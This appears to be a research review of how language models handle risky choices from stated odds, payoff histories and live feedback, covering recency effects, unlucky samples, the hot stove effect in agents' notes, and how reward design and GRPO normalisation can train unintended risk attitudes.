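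Training for reasoning narrowed the gap much less among the smaller models with downloadable weights. Nearly all of them moved sharply away from expected value when given lists, although the larger ones stayed closer to it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's β fell from 1,000 for described gains to 7 for gains in a list, while the β of the much larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell only from 726 to 668. Ge and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which may partly explain these results, because a small reasoning model could run out of room while adding up 200 payoffs.

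Researchers can examine separate stages of training in the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. On described gambles, the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model was already highly consistent after the fine-tuning on examples, and the later stages changed little. Ge and colleagues suggest that reasoning and conversational models begin to differ during this early fine-tuning, and they see no systematic effect from the later stages.

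The paper's figures for histories fit that conclusion less well. The same model's β for gains was about 22 after fine-tuning on examples and 1,000 after training on pairs of answers. That could be a quirk of one small model, but it could also mean that models learn to handle histories later than stated odds. In any case, rewarding a model for correct answers is different from rewarding it for the outcomes of its gambles, so the comparison can't show what attitude a model would learn from experienced gambles.

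Ge and colleagues used too few gambles to study how format, framing and requests for an explanation interact. They also pooled the 20-payoff and 100-payoff lists in their main results, although the two can produce noticeably different behaviour.

### Choices with live feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 110 people. Each person and each run of a model faced one of the four tasks below for 100 rounds, with feedback on both options. Each model completed 40 runs per task in each format. The last five columns show the percentage of choices for option B.

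| Option A | Option B | Gemini, all | Gemini, chat | GPT, all | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for sure | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise −10 | 74 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 71 |
| 0 for sure | −1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 10 | 16 | 14 | 33 | 49 | 28 |
| 6 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 8 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 (pays in the same rounds as A) | 96 | 67 | 77 | 59 | 91 |
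| 6 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 9 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 (pays when A does not) | 61 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 65 |

Both models took the gamble in the top row most of the time, although it loses 0.1 per round on average, and mostly turned down the one in the row below, which gains 0.1 per round. Both patterns are consistent with the models underweighting the rare outcome, and in most cases they showed this tendency more strongly than people did.

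A simpler rule, picking whichever option just paid more, also predicts most of these choices and can look like a risk attitude. On average, the models' choices matched it in 78% to 91% of rounds, compared with 67% for people. After a rare −10 or +10, the models reacted strongly in the next round and hardly at all in the round after that. GPT-4o mini's 49% on the +10 gamble in the chat format has a different cause. In 92% of rounds there, its choices matched a rule of switching after any payoff that isn't positive. The sure option always pays 0 and the gamble usually pays −1, so a model that follows this rule switches almost every round. It ends up choosing each option about half the time, so the 49% isn't evidence that GPT-4o mini was indifferent between them.

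The bottom two rows test whether the model can learn which of two similar options is better. This should be easy when B never pays less than A, and Gemini chose B 96% of the time when each prompt included the full record. When the two options took turns paying, most of the model runs still chose B only about 50% of the time, even though B was worth 1.5 more per round.

Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment shows choices that look like underweighting of rare events, but it does not measure a description–experience gap because they did not show any model or person the same gambles with stated odds. Ge and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a study of that gap. If GPT-4o mini would also have taken the −10 gamble after reading its odds, there would be no gap.

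More recent work uses bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, told GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model that they were space explorers looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. The prompt listed the earlier trips, with results only for the planet visited each time, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Each model did 200 runs of 100 trips under each setting.

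When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models usually settled on one of them. At the least random setting, the models made at least four-fifths of their trips to one planet in 90% to 97% of runs, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, they went to X on 95% to 98% of trips. This preference for X may not reflect learning, because the models nearly always began with X and Wang and colleagues never made Y the better planet. A model that repeated its first choice regardless of rewards would have done at least as well.

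Bandit tasks like this one don't measure a risk attitude. Both planets pay either 100 coins or nothing, so cautious and bold agents should both prefer the one that pays more often. But these tasks do show how a model could appear to have a risk attitude. If one option were riskier and a model settled on one this early, whether it looked risk-averse or risk-seeking would depend on luck in the first few rounds.

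Early commitment appears in more than one set-up. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two peers was better at a job. In most runs, they gave nearly all the work to one peer from the first few rounds, often the worse one. Training on bandit tasks doesn't necessarily prevent this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models lost less overall but permanently abandoned the best option more often than before training.

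Models can also learn well from live feedback. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test with four decks of cards. Two decks pay more per card but lose money over time because of their penalties, while the other two pay less per card but make money over time. All five models outscored the human participants, and four came close to the score of a standard learning algorithm.

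The two good decks had the same long-run value, but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer ones. By the last ten rounds, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the deck with rare penalties, while the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, leaned towards the deck with frequent small ones. In a separate game with stated odds, those two had been the boldest, staking around 90% of their points whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. The games differ in too many other ways for this contrast to establish a description–experience gap, with bold choices from description and cautious ones from experience. An agent that wants points may also stake a lot at favourable odds just because it has calculated the expected value.

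Some experiments both describe the gambles and show their outcomes, which makes them hard to use for this question. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the odds of each gamble and then revealed its outcome, over 90 rounds. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than earlier OpenAI models and about as often as people. We can't tell whether the stated odds or the outcomes led to this result, because each model saw both.

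### Raising the stakes after a loss

In most of the experiments so far, a model could only choose between fixed options. An agent with a budget also decides how much to stake, and it can change the amount after a loss. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six older or smaller models $100 and a slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake. Each bet lost 10% of its stake on average, so the best plan was not to play. Only some of the prompts stated the odds. In half of the games each bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. It could stop at any time.

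The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games with fixed bets and 5% to 72% of games in which they chose their own bets. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, at 72.3%, up from 0.4% with fixed bets.

Lee and colleagues interpret part of this as loss chasing, or taking more risk after a loss to try to win the money back. When models chose their own bets, the share of their balance that they staked rose by 58% on average after a loss, compared with 10% when bets were fixed. That comparison probably exaggerates the chasing, because repeating the same bet after a loss automatically stakes a larger share of the balance, and the increase is steeper for larger bets. With a starting balance of $100, a model that lost a $10 bet and repeated it would show a rise of 11%, while one that lost a $37 bet and repeated it would show a rise of 59%. Lee and colleagues note this problem, so they describe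 the measure as exposure to risk after a loss.

The follow-up experiments are more informative. Three of the models had the same maximum bet in both conditions, and their bankruptcy rates were still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when they could bet less than the maximum. With the maximum at $70, GPT-4o mini typically bet $15 to $20 and kept going for 17 to 20 rounds, because small bets kept it in a losing game for longer.

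With Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues then added one freedom at a time:

| What the model could choose | Share of games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every bet was $70 | 2% |
| One bet size of up to $70, kept for the whole game | 5% |
| A new bet of up to $70 in every round | 85% |
| A new bet of up to its $100 balance in every round | 80% |

Nearly all of the difference came from letting the model choose again after each result. The fixed $70 bet is an awkward baseline, though, because one loss leaves $30, too little for another $70 bet. In a repeat of the comparison, the model also declined to play at all in many of the fixed-bet games.

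A separate investment game is better evidence about risk attitude, because its most and least variable gambles had the same expected loss. When prompted to set their own profit target, the models chose the most variable gamble 38% to 42% of the time, compared with 26% to 32% without that prompt. Bankruptcies rose from about 19% to 36% of games. Telling the models to maximise reward had no such effect. A model's apparent appetite for risk can therefore depend on whether it has a target, which a test with one-off gambles would not reveal.

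### Have reasoning models closed the gap?

GPT-5.1 can average 100 payoffs from a tidy list, which suggests that it hardly needs to be told the odds. But live choices also require a model to collect the right evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their task, a player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Some buttons may be unavailable on any given round. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the 90% button.

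The best possible strategy finds the button in 67.8% of games. Human participants and the best models both found it in about 61%. To find out where a player went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence that player had collected. The gap between that rate and 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling, and the rest of the player's shortfall is the loss from drawing poor conclusions.

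Longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, and several models then matched or beat people. It reduced the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0 points. Every model sampled worse than people, and all but one of these differences were statistically significant. Presses in this game earned nothing, so the game doesn't measure risk attitude. But if reasoning improves sampling this little in general, a reasoning model making live choices could still misjudge a risky option because it tried the option too rarely.

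An agent may also have trouble reading outcomes from its own records. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, had to work out the current state of a system from a 1,024-line log in which later operations depended on earlier ones. It answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, compared with all 40 when the prompt gave the final state directly. Working out an average payoff requires less precision, because missing a few lines changes the answer only slightly. Still, doing well with a clean list is weak evidence that a model can do the same with a long log where payoffs are scattered among other events.

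Models may also give new results too much weight. In a more realistic task from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for the best candidate over several rounds of results. All of them drew stronger conclusions from new data than a rational agent would have, both in the beliefs they stated and in what they chose to test.

So at least the leading reasoning models have closed most of the gap when they see outcomes in a list, but nobody has shown that they have closed it when they work as agents. To find out, someone would have to give a current model the same gambles as stated odds, as a list of outcomes, as live choices and as entries in a working log, which none of these studies does.

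### Chance outcomes in an agent's notes

Many agents write notes to themselves after a task and read them before the next one. A note can turn a single unlucky outcome into lasting advice. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 current models and 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same. A log showed that one had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%.

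In the main test, the previous run had used the better tool, which failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the complete log, news of the failure, and the lesson, and had to name the tool it would use next. It named the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

No attitude to risk can justify that choice. Each tool either works or fails, at the same cost, so the one that works more often is better for both cautious and bold agents. The lesson also added no information to the log and the failure report. But one failure might be a sign that the tool has just broken. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which ruled this out. The effect was about 4 percentage points with those logs and 18 with the others, so only the 4-point effect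 is clearly a mistake.

The results varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max named the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance". Some of the misleading lessons said to switch tools if an error occurred during a run, and in the next session the model applied this advice to its first choice.

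A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect: models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. If the same asymmetry held for gambles, an agent's notes would lead it to avoid options that sometimes fail, but would rarely lead it to choose ones that sometimes succeed. Over many tasks, the agent could come to look risk-averse even if the underlying model was risk-neutral about stated odds. Nakayashiki tested only one lesson at a time, so whether the effect builds up is unknown.

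The rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when the instructions for writing lessons included advice to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when the instructions were the same after successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. Mistral Large 4's rate changed little. It was 16.9% with the original instructions, 18.4% with the advice about judging decisions and 15.2% with the uniform instructions.

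## Finding out what causes a gap

A model may turn down a gamble when given the odds but take it after seeing a list of payoffs, even if its attitude to risk is the same in both cases. The list might contain more wins than the odds imply, or the model might have used only the last few payoffs. The gap is evidence of a different risk attitude only once researchers have ruled out explanations like these.

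There are five possible causes of a gap to check: unlucky samples, doubt about the true odds, the format of the information, memory (including favouring recent results), and avoidance of an option after a bad result. Each has a control that changes only one thing.

### Separating four of the causes in people

Cubitt and colleagues tested the first four in one experiment. They randomly assigned 198 people to five versions of a task in which each gamble was a deck of cards in two colours. In one deck, 10% of the cards were worth £16 and the rest nothing. One group read the percentages, and the others drew cards one at a time. Everyone then chose between the gamble and a series of sure amounts. The researchers used these choices to calculate decision weights, after allowing for the curve in each person's utility. A weight above 0.10 on a 10% chance means the person overweighted it.

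| What people had to go on | Median weight on a 10% chance of £16 | Median weight on a 90% chance of £16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| All 40 cards in the deck, with a record on screen | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| All 40 cards, with no record | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| All 40 cards, with a record, but not told that this was the whole deck | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 18 cards, with a record, in which the rare colour came up too seldom | 0.09 | 1.00 |

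Some people saw the whole deck, knew they had seen all of it, and had the record in front of them. They had the same information as people who read the percentages, so a difference between the two groups comes from the format. Removing the record tests the effect of memory. Keeping the record but not telling people they have seen the whole deck tests the effect of doubt about the odds. Cutting the draws to 18, a number that cannot reproduce the true percentages, then tests the effect of a misleading sample.

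On a simple count, people who read the odds made choices that fit overweighting the rare outcome 9.35 percentage points more often than everyone else. Of the four causes, only a misleading sample had a statistically significant effect by itself, and only when the rare outcome came up less often than its true odds. In the table, for example, people who had seen too few worthless cards treated a 90% chance of £16 as almost certain.

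The other three causes all shifted choices in the expected direction, but not significantly on this measure. With about 40 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Memory probably matters in combination with format. People who drew the cards without a record weighted a 2.5% chance of winning at only 0.02, while people who read the odds weighted it at 0.10, a significant difference.

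Only one of these four causes, doubt about the odds, involves a preference. Even then, disliking unknown odds is different from disliking risk, since someone may be happy to bet on a fair coin but not on one that might be bent.

### Unlucky samples

Suppose a gamble pays 32 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 3. The gamble is worth 3.2 on average, so a risk-neutral agent that reads the odds always takes it. An agent that sees n draws instead of the odds has a 0.9ⁿ chance of never seeing the 32.

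| Number of draws | Chance of seeing no win | Chance that the gamble's average beats 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 12% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 55% |

Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur say in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* that people typically draw 10 times per option. Here, 35% of samples of that size would contain no win. Someone with such a sample has good reason to take the sure 3, because as far as they know the gamble never wins.

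Longer lists fix only part of the problem. With 100 draws, the model almost certainly sees some wins, but it needs at least 10 for the average payoff to beat 3, and it gets that many only 55% of the time. A perfectly risk-neutral model would therefore take the gamble every time from a description but only 55% of the time from lists of 100 payoffs, a gap of 45 percentage points with no change in risk attitude.

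As a control, the experimenter describes the gamble using the frequencies the model actually saw. Psychologists call this yoking. If the model's list had one win in 20, the experimenter opens a fresh conversation and offers a 5% chance of 32 against the sure 3. The risk-neutral model turns down the gamble in both cases, and the gap disappears. In a task with live choices, the frequencies change every round, so the description has to use the frequencies the model had seen when it made its choice.

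Yoking fails if the sample never included the rare outcome, because the description then contains no risk. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, excluded such cases from their main analysis. They also told everyone which payoffs were possible, since a person who has never seen a 32 may not know it is possible. For a model, it may be easier to build the lists by hand, with exactly two wins in every 20 payoffs.

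The human gap that remains after controls like these is hard to interpret. Some of the studies that Klingebiel and Zhu review still found a gap after yoking, and others did not. Two analyses that Tiede and colleagues cite fitted choices to the frequencies people had actually seen. Unlike Cubitt and colleagues, both found that people gave rare outcomes more weight after experience than after description. So a large share of the human gap is a difference in information, and it would be unwise to expect a model to have a particular gap once that difference is removed.

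### Doubt about the odds

Even a list of outcomes that matches the true odds exactly leaves some doubt about them. Klingebiel and Zhu give the example of a manager whose existing product reliably earns $2 million. She has seen five launches of a new product. One earned $12 million and the other four earned nothing. The new product earns more on average if it succeeds more than one time in six. If someone tells her that the success rate is 20%, she knows that the new product is better on average. If she has seen only the five launches, and thought every success rate equally likely beforehand, there is still a 26% chance that the true rate is below one in six.

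Doubt can also make an agent more willing to take a risk. With the same starting assumption, the manager's best estimate of the success rate is (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29%, above the 20% she observed. She would seem to overweight the rare success, although she is handling the evidence correctly. Likewise, a model that knows a win is possible but has seen none in seven draws could reasonably put the chance of a win at one in nine. Yoking to the observed frequency would make this estimate look like a distortion.

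An experimenter can measure the effect of doubt about the odds by giving the model the same list of payoffs in two prompts. One prompt describes the list as a record of past payoffs. The other says that the listed payoffs are the only possible outcomes, that they are equally likely, and that one will be drawn at random. Any difference between the model's responses to the two prompts is due to doubt about the odds.

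Klingebiel and Zhu used a related comparison to estimate how much of the human gap comes from having to infer the odds. In two experiments with 513 people in total, some drew their own samples, some read the record of another person's sample, and some read that sample's frequencies as stated probabilities. Reading a record instead of stated probabilities accounted for 33% of the gap. Drawing the samples oneself accounted for the rest, although this part was not statistically significant on its own.

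A model that reads a history of outcomes is in the same position as the people who read someone else's record. If models resembled people, most of the gap would appear only when the models made their own choices, and tests that use such histories would miss it.

### The format of the information

An experimenter can show a model the same evidence as "10%", as "2 wins in 20 draws" or as 20 separate payoffs. If the prompt says that the draws are the complete set, the first two differ only in wording. If the model chooses differently when it sees the separate payoffs instead of the win count, that suggests it has trouble adding them up. The experimenter can check by asking it for the number of wins. If the model miscounts, it has misread the evidence, and its choice is a poor measure of its attitude to risk.

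The effect of an option's format may depend on the format of the other option. Tiede and colleagues had people choose between one option with stated odds and another that they had to sample. People seemed to treat the payoffs and probabilities of both options in the same way, even though choices between two described options differed clearly from choices between two sampled ones. Agents will often face mixed choices, such as between a familiar supplier and one that publishes its failure rate. A gap found by comparing fully described choices with fully sampled ones may not carry over to mixed choices.

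### Favouring the latest result

Horowitz and Plonsky's first two tasks show how recency can look like a risk attitude. Both offer a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble. The gamble usually yields 1 but sometimes −10 in the first task, and usually −1 but sometimes 10 in the second.

The rule of picking whichever option paid more in the last round can look risk-seeking or risk-averse, although it involves no attitude to risk. In the first task, the gamble pays more than 0 in 90% of rounds, so the rule selects it 90% of the time. This looks risk-seeking because the gamble loses on average. In the second task, the gamble pays more than 0 in only 10% of rounds, so the rule selects it 10% of the time. This looks risk-averse because the gamble gains on average.

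A longer memory weakens the effect only slowly. A rule that compares averages over the last five rounds still takes the losing gamble whenever none of those rounds included a −10, which happens 59% of the time. With seven rounds, this falls to 48%, the same as the chance of missing a 10% event in seven draws. A short memory is in effect a small sample, and Cubitt and colleagues suggest this is why forgetting and unlucky samples affect people similarly.

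To tell recency apart from a settled attitude, researchers can look at the choices made after the rare outcome. An agent following the last-round rule always drops the gamble after a −10 and returns to it as soon as it pays 1 again. An agent that knows the odds and has a fixed attitude has no reason to react. The models in this experiment reacted much as the rule predicts, but people's response to the rare outcome was weakest three rounds later and then grew again. People who had just chosen the sure 0 were also more likely to switch to the gamble after it paid −10 (58%) than after it paid 1 (48%). Horowitz and Plonsky think people were looking for patterns in the sequence. If so, models and people appear to underweight rare outcomes for different reasons.

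When the model is given a ready-made list of payoffs, a simpler control is to shuffle the list and ask again. Shuffling doesn't change the odds, so if the model's choice changes when a loss moves from the start of the list to the end, the model is responding to the loss's position.

Guiomar and colleagues describe how to measure this effect in live play by fitting a memory parameter β to an agent's choices. When β is positive, the weight of a piece of evidence is multiplied by e^(−β) each round. At a β of 0.5, evidence from three rounds ago counts for 22% as much as the newest evidence. A β of zero means perfect memory, and a negative β means that the earliest evidence counts most. The sign matters because an agent that gives too much weight to early evidence needs a different fix from one that forgets it.

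### The hot stove effect

An agent that chooses between options may drop one after a bad result and never find out that the result was bad luck. If a good result makes it too optimistic about an option, it keeps choosing that option and soon finds out that it is worse than it seemed. The agent therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. In 1996, James March described how this kind of learning can produce risk aversion. He and Jerker Denrell named it the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

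Suppose a learner chooses between a sure 0 and a fair coin toss that pays 1 or loses 1. Both are worth 0 on average. The learner tosses the coin until its total falls below zero, then switches to the sure 0. Since the sure option teaches it nothing about the coin, it never goes back. For even n, the chance that a learner is still tossing after n tosses is C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ, where C(n, n/2) counts the ways to get equal numbers of heads and tails. This chance is about 25% after 10 tosses and 8% after 100. By then, 92% of these learners avoid a gamble with the same average payoff as the sure option, and an observer would call them risk-averse.

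Suppose the learner also sees how the coin lands in the rounds it sits out, and counts those results in its total. Under the same rule, it would choose the coin 54% of the time after 100 rounds (more than half because it tosses when the total is exactly zero). Seeing both payoffs therefore removes the apparent risk aversion.

Without that extra feedback, the learner can permanently give up a better option. If the coin wins 55% of the time, it gains 0.1 per toss on average, but the learner's total still has a 0.45/0.55, or 82%, chance of eventually falling below zero.

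An algorithm that occasionally goes back to the gamble may still learn to avoid it. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and sometimes picks at random. If the random choices become rarer over time but never stop entirely, the algorithm chooses the sure 0 over the fair coin with probability approaching 1. They also prove that either of two corrections makes the algorithm risk-neutral under certain conditions. One gives more weight to payoffs from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried.

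A learner can underrate an option without abandoning it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws twice from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two draws average above zero, it takes ten more, and otherwise it takes only one more. An unlucky start therefore affects the final average more than a lucky one, because fewer new draws dilute it. Across learners, the final average has a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. If the standard deviation is five times as large, so is the bias. The learner therefore underrates a variable option more than a steady one, which looks like risk aversion.

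Careful reasoning helps only partly. Denrell shows that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule have no bias on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed and learners sample more after good results, more than half of these learners still end up with an estimate below the prior mean.

The best gamble for detecting the hot stove effect is an even one like the fair coin. It has no rare outcome to miss or forget, so the other causes shouldn't push choices towards the sure option. The experimenter compares a version in which the model sees only the payoff of the option it chose with one in which it sees the payoffs of both options. When it isn't realistic to show both, the experimenter can make the model try each option a fixed number of times before it chooses freely.

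### Which causes researchers have tested in language models

Of the possible causes, recency has the most direct evidence. The two models Horowitz and Plonsky tested favoured the latest result even when every prompt repeated the full record, which is the closest equivalent of showing people a record on screen. The models had that record and mostly didn't use it, so this isn't forgetting in the human sense. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

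The evidence on unlucky samples, doubt and format is much less clear, because the main study changes all three at once. Ge and colleagues drew their lists at random, and their prompt called them "histories of past payoffs" without saying whether they were complete. The gap they found in conversational models could come from any of the three, or from the models' arithmetic. They don't report a version whose description matches the frequencies in the list, which would be easy to add.

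Other work covers parts of the problem. Guiomar and colleagues separated poor samples from poor conclusions, but in a game without gambles. Horowitz and Plonsky mention a 2024 study by Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz in which language models did not respond rationally to the Ellsberg paradox, a classic test that offers a choice between known and unknown odds. That test describes its options in words, so it doesn't show how a model reacts to the uncertainty that remains after seeing only a few payoffs. Cubitt and colleagues' full set of comparisons seems to have been run only on people.

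Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment could not produce a hot stove effect, because the models always saw both payoffs. The nearest evidence is in *When Greedy Wins*, which trained a small model on tasks with five options and showed it only the payoffs of the options it chose. Before training, the model never abandoned the best option for good in the first half of a 300-round test. It did so in 3 to 6 of 64 runs after reinforcement learning, depending on the reward, and in 4 after fine-tuning on example choices. The numbers are small, but forgetting can't explain them, because every prompt gave each option's average payoff and how often the model had tried it.

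The model's written reasoning suggests why this happened with one of the rewards, which rewarded the model for agreeing with a standard algorithm. The algorithm scores each option by its average plus a bonus that grows while the option goes unused, so even an option with a bad start eventually gets another try. The trained model usually wrote down a different formula, in which the bonus depended only on how often it had tried that option. When it stopped choosing an option, that option's score stayed fixed and could not recover.

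All five options had equally variable payoffs, so abandoning one for another didn't reduce risk. If one option had had less variable payoffs, the same habit could have made the model look risk-averse. Nobody appears to have tested this on a language model, with or without showing it the payoffs of the options it passed up.

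## How reinforcement learning gives a model a risk attitude

Reinforcement learning can give a model a risk attitude that nobody chose. It may come from how a developer converts money into reward, or from how the training algorithm calculates updates from rewards. Developers can also build one in on purpose.

### Neutral about reward but not about money

Standard reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize expected reward, an objective that is risk-neutral about reward. Whether the trained agent is risk-neutral about money depends on how much reward it gets for each amount of money, because the reward function is in effect its utility curve.

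Suppose an agent in training chooses between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The table shows each option's expected reward under five ways of rewarding an agent that earns x dollars.

| Reward | Sure $40 | Half chance of $100 | What the agent learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 50 | The gamble |
| x, with a cap of 50 | 40 | 25 | The sure $40 |
| 1 − e^(−0.01x), the CARA curve | 0.330 | 0.316 | The sure $40 |
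| 1 if x is at least 30, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | The sure $40 |
| 1 if x is at least 60, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | The gamble |

Only the CARA row looks like a decision about risk. A developer might add a cap just to stop one extreme result from dominating an update, or use a pass mark because it is easy to check. The pass mark has the most drastic effect. With a mark of $60, the agent would give up a sure $40 even for a 1% chance of $100, because an expected reward of 0.01 is better than 0. The models Lee and colleagues tested chose more variable gambles when the prompt told them to set a profit target, and a pass mark in the reward could train the same tendency into the weights.

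Capping the reward for each round and capping the total can also train opposite behaviour, even when both caps allow the same maximum total. Suppose the agent faces the same choice ten times. With a cap of 50 on each round, always taking the sure sum earns an expected 400 and always gambling earns 250. With a single cap of 500 on the ten-round total, always taking the sure sum still earns 400, but always gambling earns about 438, because wins make up for losses before the cap applies.

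### How GRPO can reverse a preference

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematics. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a reward. GRPO then gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean compares each response with the model's other attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards for every prompt on a similar scale, so a prompt with rewards in the hundreds doesn't outweigh one with rewards of 0 and 1.

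The division can also make a model learn to avoid the better of two options. Suppose the safe option always gives a reward of 0, while the risky one gives −1 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1. The risky option's average reward is 0.1, so a risk-neutral agent chooses it. Suppose also that the model picks each option half the time and each group has eight responses. Each response then has a 5% chance of earning +10, so the probability that a group contains no +10 is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

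A group's push on the model is the sum of the advantages of its risky picks, divided by eight. If the push is positive, the model gambles more after the update. The table gives the push for two typical groups and the average over all possible groups, weighted by probability. These are calculated values, not results from a trained model.

| Group of eight | Push without the division | Push with the division |
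|---|---|---|
| Four safe picks, four losing gambles | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Four safe picks, three losing gambles, one win | +0.44 | +0.13 |
| Average over all groups | +0.022 | −0.26 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards keeps the model from learning that the gamble is worth taking, because the rare groups with a win no longer outweigh the common groups without one. In a group with no win, the rewards are all 0 or −1, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles the push away from the gamble. A win of 10 raises the standard deviation above 3, so dividing by it cuts the push toward the gamble to less than a third.

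The figure of 0.022 without the division agrees with a general result. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that subtracting only the mean gives, on average, the true advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. Here G is 8, the risky option beats the model's current average by 0.05, and the model picks it half the time, so the expected figure is 0.05 × 0.5 × 7/8, or about 0.022.

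The problem gets worse as training continues. Once the model gambles so rarely that a group contains only one gamble, the division removes all information about the size of the payoff. The gamble gets an advantage of −2.65 if it loses 1 and +2.65 if it wins 10. Since it loses nine times out of ten, the model keeps moving away from it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. With groups that small, information about the size of the payoff is therefore lost at every stage of training.

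If the gamble instead pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, every reward in the calculation changes sign, and so does every push. The average push is −0.022 without the division and +0.26 with it. With the division, the model therefore learns to take a gamble that loses money on average, so the effect is not a general aversion to risk. After seeing live payoffs, Horowitz and Plonsky's models mostly took this same losing gamble and turned down the winning one. GRPO could thus train a model to choose as if it underweighted rare events. The reason would be roughly the one Blavatskyy suggested for people, which is that the option that wins more often is favored regardless of how much it wins.

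### When the calculation applies

Large enough groups remove the problem, though rarer wins require larger groups. For the gamble with the rare +10, and a model that still picks each option half the time, the average push is about −0.02 with 64 responses per group and turns slightly positive by 128. A group that size usually contains several wins, so its standard deviation depends less on whether there was a win at all. *SocialRL* (2026) derives a similar result for a multi-turn version of GRPO, in which the bias from finite groups shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to group size.

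Rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong don't cause the reversal either, because the response that succeeds more often has the higher expected advantage, with or without the division. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that in this case GRPO still maximises the chance of a correct answer, although on a rescaled measure of that chance. Ordinary training on maths problems therefore shouldn't teach a model to avoid good gambles in this way, but training an agent on rewards that vary in size, such as profits or game scores, could do so.

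A developer can also leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO, a variant by Liu and colleagues, does this. There are also independent reasons to remove the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were noisy but made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. A developer who knows the odds can also reward each gamble with its expected value instead of a random payoff. Every risky pick then earns 0.1, every safe pick earns 0, and any group that contains both pushes the model towards the gamble.

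The calculation covers the average push at one point in training and leaves out features of real training runs such as clipping, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. There is still some reason to trust this kind of arithmetic. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated where the division should make training settle for a different reward, one that depended on the rest of the group's answers, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended up within 0.01 of the prediction. A direct test would be to train one model on the two rare-event gambles with the division and another without it, then offer both models new gambles in a fresh conversation.

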